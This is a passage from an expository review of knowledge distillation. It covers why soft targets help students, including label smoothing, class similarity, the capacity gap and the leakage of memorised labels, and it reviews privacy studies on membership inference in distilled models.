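Hinton and colleagues hoped to use the 3% effect on JFT, Google's internal collection of 100 million labelled images. Training a whole ensemble would have taken years, so they added 61 specialists to the existing classifier, the "generalist". Each specialist covered 300 classes and grouped the rest into a single "dustbin" class. Adding the specialists raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. More than half the test images belonged to classes that no specialist covered, and the gains were generally larger for classes that several covered. The specialists overfitted easily, though early stopping controlled this in these experiments. Hinton and colleagues proposed to improve on this by having each specialist predict all 15,000 classes, learning from labels on its own classes and from the generalist's soft targets on the rest. They wrote that they were "currently exploring this approach"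 but gave no results. They also had not yet distilled the specialists back into a single network.

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) later tested a similar idea by teaching a network trained on ImageNet to recognise bird species, using only the bird photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 57.0% to 50.9%. Training it to also match its original outputs on the bird photographs kept ImageNet accuracy at 54.7%, and gave slightly better accuracy on the birds than ordinary fine-tuning did. Other ways of keeping the old outputs steady worked about as well, so the benefit didn't depend on the details of Hinton's loss.

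Distilling specialists into one network is now part of how some large language models are made. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training one model on the full output probabilities of more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. However, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found, in experiments with models of three sizes, that a student with several specialist teachers did no better than a student of the best single specialist. The signal from the instruction-following specialist varied several times as much as the mathematics specialist's and dominated training. Scaling down this signal produced most of the improvement.

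### Two explanations for the same gains

Hinton's slides list two reasons why soft targets prevent overfitting: they keep the student from becoming overconfident, and they let each example constrain the weights much more. The first reason could hold even if the teacher spread its leftover probability evenly over the wrong answers. The second depends on differences among the probabilities of those answers, where Hinton located the dark knowledge.

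The missing-digit result depends on those differences, because the student couldn't learn from evenly spread targets which 8s look like 3s. The drop from 146 errors to 74 and the 57.0% on speech are harder to interpret, because Hinton and colleagues never trained a student on evenly spread targets. The closest comparison in the slides is with arranging the classes in a tree and training a network to predict the broader categories along with the exact class. They write that this helps, but much less than soft targets from a good model. They give no figures, and a tree also changes the targets in other ways, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

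## Which part of a soft target helps the student

Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog", 0.08 for "wolf" and very little for anything else. Researchers have proposed five explanations of why a student learns more from these numbers than from the label "dog":

- Class similarity, Hinton's own explanation: "wolf" gets far more than "car", so the student learns what this dog looks like.
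- Regularisation, meaning anything that limits overfitting: 0.9 is less than 1, so the student doesn't become overconfident.
- Example weighting: the teacher might give "dog" only 0.6 for a blurred photograph, so the student learns less from blurred photographs than from clear ones.
- Better probabilities: if one in ten photographs like this really shows some other animal, 0.9 is closer to the truth than 1.
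- Features: the teacher's numbers depend on visual details that the student would not have learned to detect by itself.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. To find out how much each matters, researchers have altered the targets to remove one property and measured how much of the benefit remained.

### Soft targets without a teacher

The comparison missing from Hinton and colleagues' experiments is with evenly spread targets, which a method called label smoothing produces without any teacher. It takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability away from the correct class and divides it equally among all $K$ classes:

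$$t_i = (1 - \alpha)\, y_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $y_i$ is the hard target. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 classes, the correct class gets 0.901 and every other class gets 0.001. With a hard target, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, however large it already is. With this smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln 901$, or about 6.8, and rises if the gap grows further. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, list gains from smoothing in vision, translation and speech. On ImageNet, for example, smoothing lowered one network's error from 23.1% to 22.8%.

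Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* that distillation at $T = 1$ has the same form as label smoothing. If the loss includes the labels, the student's overall target is $(1-\alpha)\,y_i + \alpha\, p_i$, where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability. Replacing $p_i$ with $1/K$ gives label smoothing. They then tested how good the teacher's probabilities had to be to help the student. The table shows their results for MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100.

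| Source of the soft targets | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 68.4% |
| Label smoothing | 69.3% |
| ResNet-18 after one pass through the data (15.5% accurate) | 70.7% |
| Hand-made targets | 70.9% |
| An earlier copy of the student | 71.0% |
| Fully trained ResNet-18 (75.9% accurate) | 71.1% |
| Fully trained ResNeXt-29 (81.0% accurate) | 71.7% |

For the hand-made targets, Yuan and colleagues gave the correct class 0.99, split the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other classes, and softened the result at a temperature of 20 or more. To match such a target, the student must put the correct logit about 9.2 above all the others and make the others equal. The target contains no information about which classes are alike, yet it raised the student's accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for a fully trained ResNet-18 teacher. ResNet-18 also improved, from 75.9%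 to 77.3%, when its usual student, MobileNetV2, served as its teacher. Yuan and colleagues conclude that regularisation is at least as important as class similarity.

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2015) had already described the teacher as a regulariser in *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer*. They used a simple network to teach a more complex one to recognise speech, and the student's word error rate fell from 13.6% to 10.6%. The student's accuracy fell on the training frames but rose on held-out frames, as one would expect from regularisation. They call the teacher the weaker model, but its word error rate was 11.4%, lower than the student's 13.6% before distillation, so it may also have passed on useful knowledge.

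The hand-made targets are better evidence for regularisation than those from the ResNet-18 with 15.5% accuracy, because the ResNet-18's targets may reflect some knowledge of the classes. Guessing would give 1%, and after one pass through the data the network may well have learned to tell animals from vehicles.

Weak teachers also seem safe only when labels correct their mistakes, as in Yuan and colleagues' loss. In *Born Again Neural Networks*, Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues used a network with a 30.1% error rate on CIFAR-100 to teach a much better network design, apparently without labels. The student's error rate was 24.9%, compared with 17.7% when the same design was trained on labels.

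The regularisation account has most difficulty explaining results from students with little data. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared label smoothing with distillation on different fractions of CIFAR-100, using a teacher trained on the whole set. Smoothing added about half a point at every size, so regularisation of this kind can't explain the 25 points that distillation added when the student had a tenth of the data. But the teacher was also trained on the other 90% of the photographs, and the comparison doesn't show which part of its output carried what it had learned from them.

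*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) compared distillation and label smoothing on four text-classification tasks and found that in most settings they moved the student's confidence in opposite directions. Label smoothing always discourages high confidence, whereas a distilled student tends to take on its teacher's level of confidence.

### Weighting the examples and shuffling the wrong answers

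Furlanello and colleagues mostly studied self-distillation, in which the teacher and student have the same design and size. The students usually did better than their teachers. Self-distillation rules out a larger teacher as the reason, which makes it convenient for studying the other explanations.

At $T = 1$, the gradient for the correct class's logit is $q - 1$ with an ordinary label and $q - p$ with a teacher, where $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities the student and teacher give that class. If $p$ is 0.99, the two gradients are almost the same. If $p$ is 0.5, the push towards the label is much weaker with a teacher and disappears once the student also reaches 0.5. A teacher might therefore help just by reducing the influence of ambiguous or mislabelled examples, and the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers might not matter.

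To test this, Furlanello and colleagues trained students on ordinary labels but weighted each example by the teacher's highest probability. In a second experiment, they kept the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffled the rest among the other classes. The 0.08 for "wolf" might then go to "toaster". Shuffling preserves the teacher's confidence and the unevenness of the remaining probabilities but destroys the information about which classes are alike. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-100 for four DenseNets.

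| Approximate number of weights | Teacher | Full soft targets | Shuffled targets | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 22 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 50 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

On average, the full soft targets lowered the error by 1.0 point, the shuffled targets by 0.4 and the weights by 0.1. Shuffling removed more than half the benefit, which suggests that class similarity was the largest part of it. Frank and Davis's later experiments support this, since their students also did worse with shuffled targets. But class similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled targets still helped, as Furlanello and colleagues stress. Weighting has the least support, since it improved two networks, left one unchanged and made the largest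 one worse.

These differences are small compared with chance variation. Two students of the smallest teacher that differed only in their random starting weights had errors of 16.95% and 17.61%, so the averages are more reliable than any single row.

Furlanello and colleagues also used each student as the teacher of the next. Further generations brought smaller and less regular gains. For the network with 16 million weights, the errors in three successive generations were 16.6%, 16.4% and 16.7%. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett gave a possible reason in 2020. They proved, for a simpler kind of model, that each round of self-distillation restricts the student to a smaller set of functions, so a few rounds reduce overfitting but too many leave the model unable to fit the data. This regularisation effect explains how a student can do better than its teacher even when the teacher adds no information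 to the original data.

### A more accurate teacher that taught worse

Müller and colleagues found that regularisation isn't all that matters when they tried to replicate Hinton's digit experiment. A teacher trained with dropout had a 0.67% error rate, and its student had 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. If only regularisation mattered, the teacher trained with label smoothing should have been at least as good for its student as the one trained with dropout.

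Their explanation starts with the last layer of the network, which in effect compares the activations it receives with a template for each class and gives a higher logit to a closer match. Label smoothing trains the network to give equal logits to all the wrong classes, so the activations for every photograph of a dog should be equally far from the templates for "wolf" and "car". Photographs of dogs then form a tight cluster. With hard labels the cluster is broader, and a dog that looks like a wolf can be closer to the wolves than other dogs are. A student of the smoothed teacher therefore gets almost the same target for every dog.

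Müller and colleagues measured this loss using 300 photographs of aeroplanes and 300 of dogs. They estimated how much information the difference between the "aeroplane" and "dog" logits carried about which photograph the network had been given. This information rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing. Late in training it was slightly above one bit, the amount needed to tell an aeroplane from a dog.

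The missing information is about individual images. Knowing which dogs look like wolves is more useful than knowing that dogs in general do. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, students of ordinary teachers did better than students trained directly with label smoothing. Students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than the directly smoothed students, and sometimes did worse, even though their teachers were more accurate than the ordinary ones.

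Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion that smoothing a teacher's labels harms the student. They agreed that smoothing erases information, but argued that the loss matters little. Telling a toy poodle from a miniature poodle is more important for classification than measuring how much a poodle resembles a tench, which is a fish. Smoothing helps separate the two breeds because tighter clusters leave more space between them. In their experiments, which included ImageNet, bird species and translation, smoothing the teacher did not harm the student, whose performance depended instead on the teacher's accuracy.

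In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings by looking at temperature. At $T = 1$, the student inherited the wider space between the poodles. At higher temperatures, the student's activations for each breed moved back towards those for similar breeds, and the advantage shrank. Raising the temperature also couldn't restore the erased information. They recommend using a smoothed teacher only with $T = 1$.

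This accounts for the digit result, because Müller and colleagues had the student match the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. It fits their CIFAR-10 result less well, because they used $T = 1$ for the smoothed teachers there and the students still gained nothing over plain smoothing. CIFAR-10 has no classes as similar as two breeds of poodle, so perhaps separating its classes helped little. All three groups accept that smoothing removes information about individual images, but they disagree about when the student needs it.

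### Soft targets as less noisy labels

Suppose 70% of the blurred photographs that look a certain way show dogs and 30% show wolves. A student that sees five of them gets five labels, and by chance all five may be "dog". A good teacher would label each photograph 0.7 dog and 0.3 wolf, so the student would not depend on this luck. Aditya Menon and colleagues argue in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021) that a teacher helps if its probabilities are close to the true ones, because they make the student's training loss a less variable estimate of its loss on new data. The teacher doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its errors do less harm than the random variation in the labels would.

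Unlike Hinton's explanation, this one applies even when there are only two classes, and so only one wrong answer. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, worked out the effect for a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Let $p$ be the true probability of "yes" for some input, $q$ the student's estimate and $y$ the label, which is 1 or 0. The gradient is proportional to $q - y$, and its average squared size is

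$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q - y)^2\right] = (q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is noise from the randomness of the label. A teacher that supplies $p$ instead of a sampled label removes this noise. The term is 0.21 when $p = 0.7$, but only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$, so distillation should help most where the right answer is uncertain.

In Xie and colleagues' model, the teacher uses all the input variables and the student uses only some of them. They prove that a student trained on the teacher's outputs eventually reaches the same solution as one trained on labels, but its estimates vary less before then. Linear regression shows why the solutions match. Fitting a linear model projects the data onto the set of predictions the model can make. The student's possible predictions are a subset of the teacher's, so projecting onto the teacher's set and then onto the student's gives the same result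 as projecting directly onto the student's.

Xie and colleagues then tested the prediction about uncertainty on language models. They sorted web text by how uncertain a model was about each next token, and used a medium-sized GPT-2 model to teach a small one. The distilled student needed fewer training steps at every level of uncertainty, and the reduction was largest for the most uncertain text.

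They conclude that distillation makes training faster but does not improve the final model. But the proof is for simple models with a single best solution, and in its finite-data version the teacher learns from the same examples as the student, so it doesn't cover a student with a tenth of its teacher's data. It also doesn't establish the result for deep networks, which can reach many different solutions and whose training is often stopped early.

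### Features the student would have missed

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed in 2020 that distillation passes on features. Suppose a network can recognise cars by either their wheels or their headlights, and happens to learn the wheels. It then classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so further training on the labels does little to teach it about headlights. Another network with different random starting weights may learn the headlights instead. An ensemble of the two uses both, and its probabilities change slightly when a car's headlights resemble a motorcycle's. A student can reproduce these changes only if it learns to detect headlights too. This explains why an ensemble is better than its members and why a single student can keep much of the improvement.

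Lanzillotta and colleagues looked for signs of such a transfer by comparing which pairs of images each network represented as similar in its last hidden layer. On images, distilled students resembled their teachers much more than students trained on labels did, especially when data was scarce, even though they had been trained to match only the teacher's outputs. Distilled students with different starting weights also resembled one another. On text, however, distilled students were often less similar to their teachers than label-trained students were, so the explanation may not extend to language models.

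For a more detailed comparison, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 small networks on CIFAR-100 labels, distilled another 20 from a much larger design, and compared both groups with 20 of the large networks. They found the main patterns of activation, or features, in each network's last hidden layer and matched those that recurred across networks. The distilled students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the label-trained networks shared 96. A typical image activated about 60 features in the students, 59 in the teachers and 71 in the label-trained networks. The students had dropped many features that responded to only a few images.

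Kang and Kim call this feature-level regularisation. It makes class similarity and regularisation less distinct, because detailed targets may prevent overfitting by directing the student towards features that work for many images. Their work doesn't directly test Allen-Zhu and Li's idea, since the teachers were single networks, not ensembles.

Kang and Kim also tried to supply class similarity without a teacher. They recorded how often a network in training mistook each class for each other class, and used those rates as soft targets. The rates correlated at 0.85 with the teacher's average probabilities for the wrong classes. With the same amount of training, these targets raised one network's accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9%, but made almost no difference to a larger one and slightly harmed another. When they dominated most of the training, one network's accuracy fell to 66.3%. The method gives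 every image of a dog the same target, so its modest results are consistent with Müller and colleagues' view that differences between individual images carry much of the useful information.

### Whether students copy their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that students often still differed greatly from their teachers, even when they had enough capacity to match them perfectly. This is surprising if a student gains by taking over its teacher's knowledge. They concluded that a major reason was optimisation, because training doesn't find the weights that would reproduce the teacher, even though such weights exist. Students that matched their teachers more closely also did not always do better on new data.

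A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same accuracy, so the students in *Born Again Neural Networks* could do better than their teachers only by disagreeing with them. Lanzillotta and colleagues report an extreme case on a small set of car photographs. The teacher, a pre-trained network with a new final layer, classified 55.0% of the validation images correctly. Its student reached 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for a student trained on labels. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives a general bound consistent with this, under which a student can generalise much better than a poorly generalising teacher only by diverging further from it.

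Agreement still seems to matter when data is scarce. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how often students and teachers gave the same top answer on test images. Across different amounts of training data, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though none agreed completely. Less data could increase both the gain and the student's agreement relative to a label-trained student, so the correlation doesn't prove that agreement causes the gain. But it makes sense that agreement would help most when the teacher has learned from far more data than the student.

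A student can also copy its teacher's behaviour on kinds of input it did not train on. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared networks' decision boundaries, the places where a small change in the input changes the top answer. On coloured digits, which the students had not seen, the similarity between student and teacher was 0.42 without distillation and 0.67 with it.

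A student can also acquire a useful property that its teacher lacks. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, trained students with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. The teachers had never seen blended images, and their outputs reflected confusion more than knowledge of how classes relate. The students still became more accurate and much less overconfident than ordinary networks. Their outputs also changed more evenly than their teachers' did as the blend shifted from one image to the other. Mixup has similar effects without a teacher, so it probably caused some of these improvements.

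### When a stronger teacher gives a worse student

A more accurate teacher sometimes produces a less accurate student, a problem known as the capacity gap. Yuan and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, include a small example. MobileNetV2 reached 56.7% accuracy with a teacher that was 63.4% accurate, but 56.0% with a teacher that was 67.5% accurate. On CIFAR-100, however, the same student's accuracy rose slightly, from 71.1% to 71.7%, as the teachers' accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.0%.

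One likely cause is that a small student can't represent the function a strong teacher computes. The student can only approximate it, and its best approximation may not be its best answer to the original task. A very accurate teacher may also be so confident that its soft targets are almost the same as hard labels. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing can raise a teacher's accuracy while removing useful information, even when the teacher's size doesn't change. As a remedy, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed in 2020 distilling the large teacher into a medium-sized "teacher assistant" and then distilling the assistant into the student.

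In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a student language model's loss from its size, the amount of text used for distillation and the teacher's own loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. As the teacher gets better, the student improves at first and then gets worse. They attribute this to a gap between the teacher's and student's ability to learn, which size alone doesn't determine. That ability includes both which functions a network can represent and how well training can find a good solution.

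The formula also predicts when distillation is worthwhile. If a suitable teacher already exists, or if one teacher will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does just as well. Xie and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that, with enough data, even a student with the best possible teacher does no better than the same model trained on the original text. If a teacher has to be trained for just one student, training the student directly is generally a better use of the computation.

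Lanzillotta and colleagues found a similar crossover when the student was larger than the teacher. On a collection of books, a student with four times as many weights as its teacher did as well with ordinary training as with distillation once it had about 8% of the teacher's data. The teacher's outputs helped with less data, but with more, the more capable student had more to gain from the text itself.

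### Which explanation fits which setting

The evidence for class similarity is clearest where the student lacks examples, because it is the only one of the five explanations that directly accounts for a student recognising a digit it has never seen. Regularisation alone also can't explain how a student learns random labels that the teacher memorised. When the student has some examples of every class but far fewer than the teacher, the gains are much larger than label smoothing can produce. These gains probably come from the teacher's information about individual images, although the experiments don't separate class similarity from more accurate probabilities.

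For image classifiers trained on the teacher's full dataset, distillation usually adds only one to three percentage points. Regularisation may account for much of this gain, but how much is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues' hand-made targets produced over 90% of the usual gain for one student, while shuffled targets produced about 40% in Furlanello and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different networks and losses, and shuffling probabilities is not the same as spreading them evenly, as Yuan and colleagues did.

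More accurate probabilities matter most when the correct answer is itself uncertain, as the next word of a text often is. In such cases, distillation removes noise from the labels and can considerably reduce the training needed, even if the student would eventually have done as well without a teacher. Feature transfer could plausibly explain the success of ensembles, and the evidence from images is encouraging, but the results on text don't support it. Example weighting may help when some labels are wrong, but it explained little of the improvement on CIFAR-100.

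## How soft targets reveal examples the student never saw

A student may do well on new photographs because of its teacher, or because the photographs themselves share features, as pictures of dogs do whatever targets the student is trained on. Behrens and Zdeborová ruled out the second explanation in their missing-class test by using random inputs and labels, which have no pattern to learn. They also trained students on some of the examples that a teacher had memorised from such data and tested the students on the rest.

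In the simplest case, the inputs were points on a plane and there were three classes. The teacher, a network with 100 hidden units, classified all its points correctly, and each student trained on 60% of them. With hard targets, students got about 30% of the remaining points right, roughly the rate for guessing. With soft targets, they got about 50%. In a version with 20 classes and larger networks, students got about 6% right with hard targets and about 66% with soft targets. Because the labels were random, nobody could have worked out the held-out ones from the labels of the other points, so the information had to come from those points' soft targets.

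### Recovering a linear teacher

For example, suppose a very small teacher takes a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and answers "yes" or "no". It computes the logit $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, so its weights are 2 and −1, and its probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

| Input | Logit | Probability of "yes" | Hard target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| (1, 3) | −1 | 0.27 | no |

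A student that has the soft targets for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can turn each probability back into a logit with $z = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. These two logits are the first and second weights, which are the teacher's only parameters, so the student can calculate the teacher's answer for (1, 3). The hard targets for the same two inputs show only that the first weight is positive and the second negative. Weights of (2, −1) and (4, −1) both fit, but they give (1, 3) logits of −1 and 1, so the hard targets don't determine its label.

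The teacher may have memorized that (1, 3) is a "no", but it stores that answer in the same two weights that produce its other outputs. Recovering the weights therefore recovers the memorized answer too. The student learns from the teacher's exact confidence, not from which wrong answers are alike, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a general version for linear classifiers with two classes. If each input consists of $d$ numbers, a student whose weights start at zero ends up with exactly the teacher's weights, $w_*$, once it has soft targets for at least $d$ randomly drawn inputs. With fewer inputs, its weights become

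$$\hat{w} = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_*$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the directions that the inputs cover. Each training step changes the student's weights by some combination of those inputs, so the student learns nothing about any other direction. With only the soft target for (1, 0), the student in the example would learn the weights (2, 0) and wrongly answer "yes" for (1, 3). *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the theorem to a student that starts with some knowledge of its own. Such a student closes the gap between its weights and the teacher's only in the directions that the data cover.

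Security researchers had already used the same algebra to copy commercial models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes how a customer of an online prediction service can work out a model's weights from the confidence values the service returns. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that answers to $d + 1$ random queries are enough for a logistic regression with $d$ weights and a bias.

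### How many examples it takes

A student can recover memorised labels only if the teacher managed to memorise them in the first place. For logistic regression, Behrens and Zdeborová give a threshold for each condition. Let the teacher have $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, and let the student train on a fraction $\rho$ of them. When $d$ is large, a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 limits a linear classifier to about $2d$ random labels. The student has $\rho n$ soft targets and needs at least $d$ of them to identify the teacher. Full recovery therefore requires

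$$\frac{1}{\rho} \le \frac{n}{d} \le 2$$

Both conditions can hold only if the student gets at least half the examples. With $d = 1{,}600$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the measured thresholds were 1.26 and 1.96, close to the theoretical 1.25 and 2. If the teacher had 2,500 examples, a student with soft targets for 2,000 of them would classify the other 500 almost perfectly. Below the lower threshold, some information still leaks, and students with enough data scored above 55% on held-out examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Above the upper threshold, a student can still copy the teacher, including its mistakes.

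Having more classes widens the range of dataset sizes that allow full recovery. In the experiments, the number of labels the teacher could memorise grew roughly in proportion to $c/\log c$, where $c$ is the number of classes, but the number of examples the student needed hardly changed, presumably because each soft target supplies a logit for every class.

### A teacher that had not yet found the rule

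Behrens and Zdeborová also tried a task that does have a pattern. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the teacher, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), trained on 30% of them. On this task, a network first memorises its training pairs and only much later learns to answer new ones. The researchers stopped the teacher's training at three stages: when it had barely begun to generalise, when it generalised slightly better, and when it had fully learned the rule.

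At a temperature of 10, students of the least trained teacher did better on pairs the teacher had memorised than on pairs new to both networks, although the students had seen neither. When trained on enough of the teacher's pairs, they got all the held-out memorised ones right. But on pairs new to both networks, they only matched the teacher's poor accuracy, even after training five times as long as the teacher. The soft targets passed on what the teacher had memorised but kept the students from learning the rule.

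At a temperature of 0.1, the targets were close to hard labels and the choice of teacher made no difference. Students either had too little data to generalise or eventually learned the rule by themselves, even when their teacher had not learned it. High temperatures helped with the fully trained teacher, whose students needed less data and learned the rule almost immediately.

### A sudden jump in larger networks

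A student network with a hidden layer seems to have two ways to match its soft targets, while a linear student has only one. It can memorise the soft targets it has seen or find the function that produced them. To study this, Behrens and Zdeborová gave the teacher and the student 500 hidden units each and used random inputs of 1,000 numbers each, in 100 classes.

When the teacher had memorised 25,000 examples, the students memorised all their own training examples, and their held-out accuracy rose steadily as they got a larger share of the teacher's data. With 100,000 examples, students given an intermediate share had too many soft targets to memorise and too few to identify the teacher. They misclassified some of their own training examples and did worse on held-out ones than students with the same share of the smaller set. Once the share was large enough, accuracy on both training and held-out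 examples jumped to 100%.

The jump also occurred within a single training run. A student trained on 65% of the 100,000 examples stayed well short of perfect accuracy for a while, and then its accuracy on seen and held-out examples rose to 100% together. To see what it had learned before the jump, Behrens and Zdeborová trained other students on swapped targets, where each example got the soft target of a different example from the same class. Swapping preserves the correct answer but removes the target's information about that particular input. Until just before the jump, the ordinary student classified its training examples about as accurately as the students with swapped targets. It apparently started by memorising its targets and learned the teacher's function afterwards.

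Behrens and Zdeborová found that setting only the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each soft target to zero greatly worsened the performance of students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher. They suggest that the common practice of keeping only a teacher's largest probabilities may stop memorised information from passing to the student. But the test probably overstates the value of the smallest probability. They used a temperature of 20, at which even the least likely class can have an appreciable probability, so setting it to zero gives the student false information as well as removing true information. Other things a teacher has learned can still pass to the student after such cuts. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a small language model's preference for bears passed to its student most strongly when training used only the teacher's 5 to 30 most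 likely tokens at each position.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with an added layer for classification. The teacher learned to assign 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to 1,000 random classes. Students that trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the rest, while guessing would give 0.1%. In an earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, Behrens (2025) found that students could also learn held-out examples from the similarities between a teacher's internal representations of its inputs, and that leakage persisted with randomised real-world data.

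Regularisation alone can't explain these results, since a student trained with label smoothing could only guess on random data. The results don't depend on real similarities between classes either, because randomly assigned classes have none. The students learned how one particular teacher had stored its examples. In ordinary distillation there is also a pattern to learn, and the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from such leakage.

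### Memorised text in language models

In the main experiments, the networks were small, the student had the same design and size as its teacher, and it was trained on the teacher's logits for every class. Some leakage still occurred when the student and teacher differed in size. With a teacher of 500 hidden units, students with 100 to 2,000 units all learned something about held-out examples, and the smaller ones did best. But Behrens and Zdeborová leave open whether their thresholds apply to deeper networks or natural data.

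Results from a larger language model suggest that memorised text rarely passes to a much smaller student. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 12 billion weights on a million passages from the web, then distilled it into one with 1.4 billion, using the same passages as the transfer set. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, an ordinary small model trained on the same text 0.17%, and the distilled student 0.07%. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not.

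Borkar and colleagues then removed the 706 passages that the first student had memorised and distilled the teacher again. If soft targets leaked whole passages as they leaked random labels, the new student should have reproduced many of the missing ones. It reproduced only four passages, none of which the first student had memorised.

They attribute this to the student being too small to match the teacher's certainty about difficult text. Training on hard targets pushes a small model to memorise such text anyway, while soft targets let it remain uncertain. Here distillation did act as a regulariser. The test was also much stricter than Behrens and Zdeborová's, since a model has to get 50 tokens in a row right rather than choose one class. A student could learn a good deal about a passage and still fail the test.

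A higher temperature passed on more memorised examples in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments but reduced memorisation in Borkar and colleagues'. The transfer sets may explain the difference. Borkar and colleagues' student trained on the memorised passages themselves, and a higher temperature weakens the training signal for the exact next token. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, the student never saw the memorised examples and could learn about them only from the finer details of the teacher's outputs, which a higher temperature makes easier to learn.

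A teacher's probabilities may be less useful for learning real facts than for learning random labels. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) compared what a model had learned from ordinary text with how certain a potential teacher was about the same facts. By the end of its initial training, the model had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of those in the fifth the teacher was least certain about. So the facts a student still lacks are mostly ones its teacher is unsure of, whereas Behrens and Zdeborová's teachers had thoroughly memorised their random labels.

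Access to the probabilities can matter in large models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with 35 billion weights learned a numerical task from its teacher's probabilities on unrelated text. A student trained on text sampled from the same teacher learned none of the task.

### What a student reveals about private data

Some researchers have proposed distillation as a way to protect private data. A hospital, for example, could train a teacher on patient records, distil it using public data and release only the student, which was not trained on the records. This protection is incomplete if the soft targets carry information about the teacher's private training data.

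In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a teacher's predictions reveal its training examples. They used membership inference, which means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. In one case, using only the teacher's predictions for ten other images, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot rated them as slightly more bird-like.

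Distillation reduced the average risk, but many examples remained almost as exposed as before. Higher temperatures made the attack slightly more successful, as expected if the details of the soft targets carry the information. The attack on the teacher's predictions required thousands of extra models for comparison, so Jagielski and colleagues present it more as an explanation of the leak than as a practical threat.

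Later studies found similar leaks in language models. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students distilled on public text still reveal who was in the teacher's private data, to a degree that depends on the method. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. They gave the teacher reference answers that the student never saw, and could often tell from the finished student which records the teacher had used. Detecting that a record was used is much easier than extracting its contents, which may be why these attacks succeed while Borkar and colleagues found so little copied text.

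### Leaked test answers

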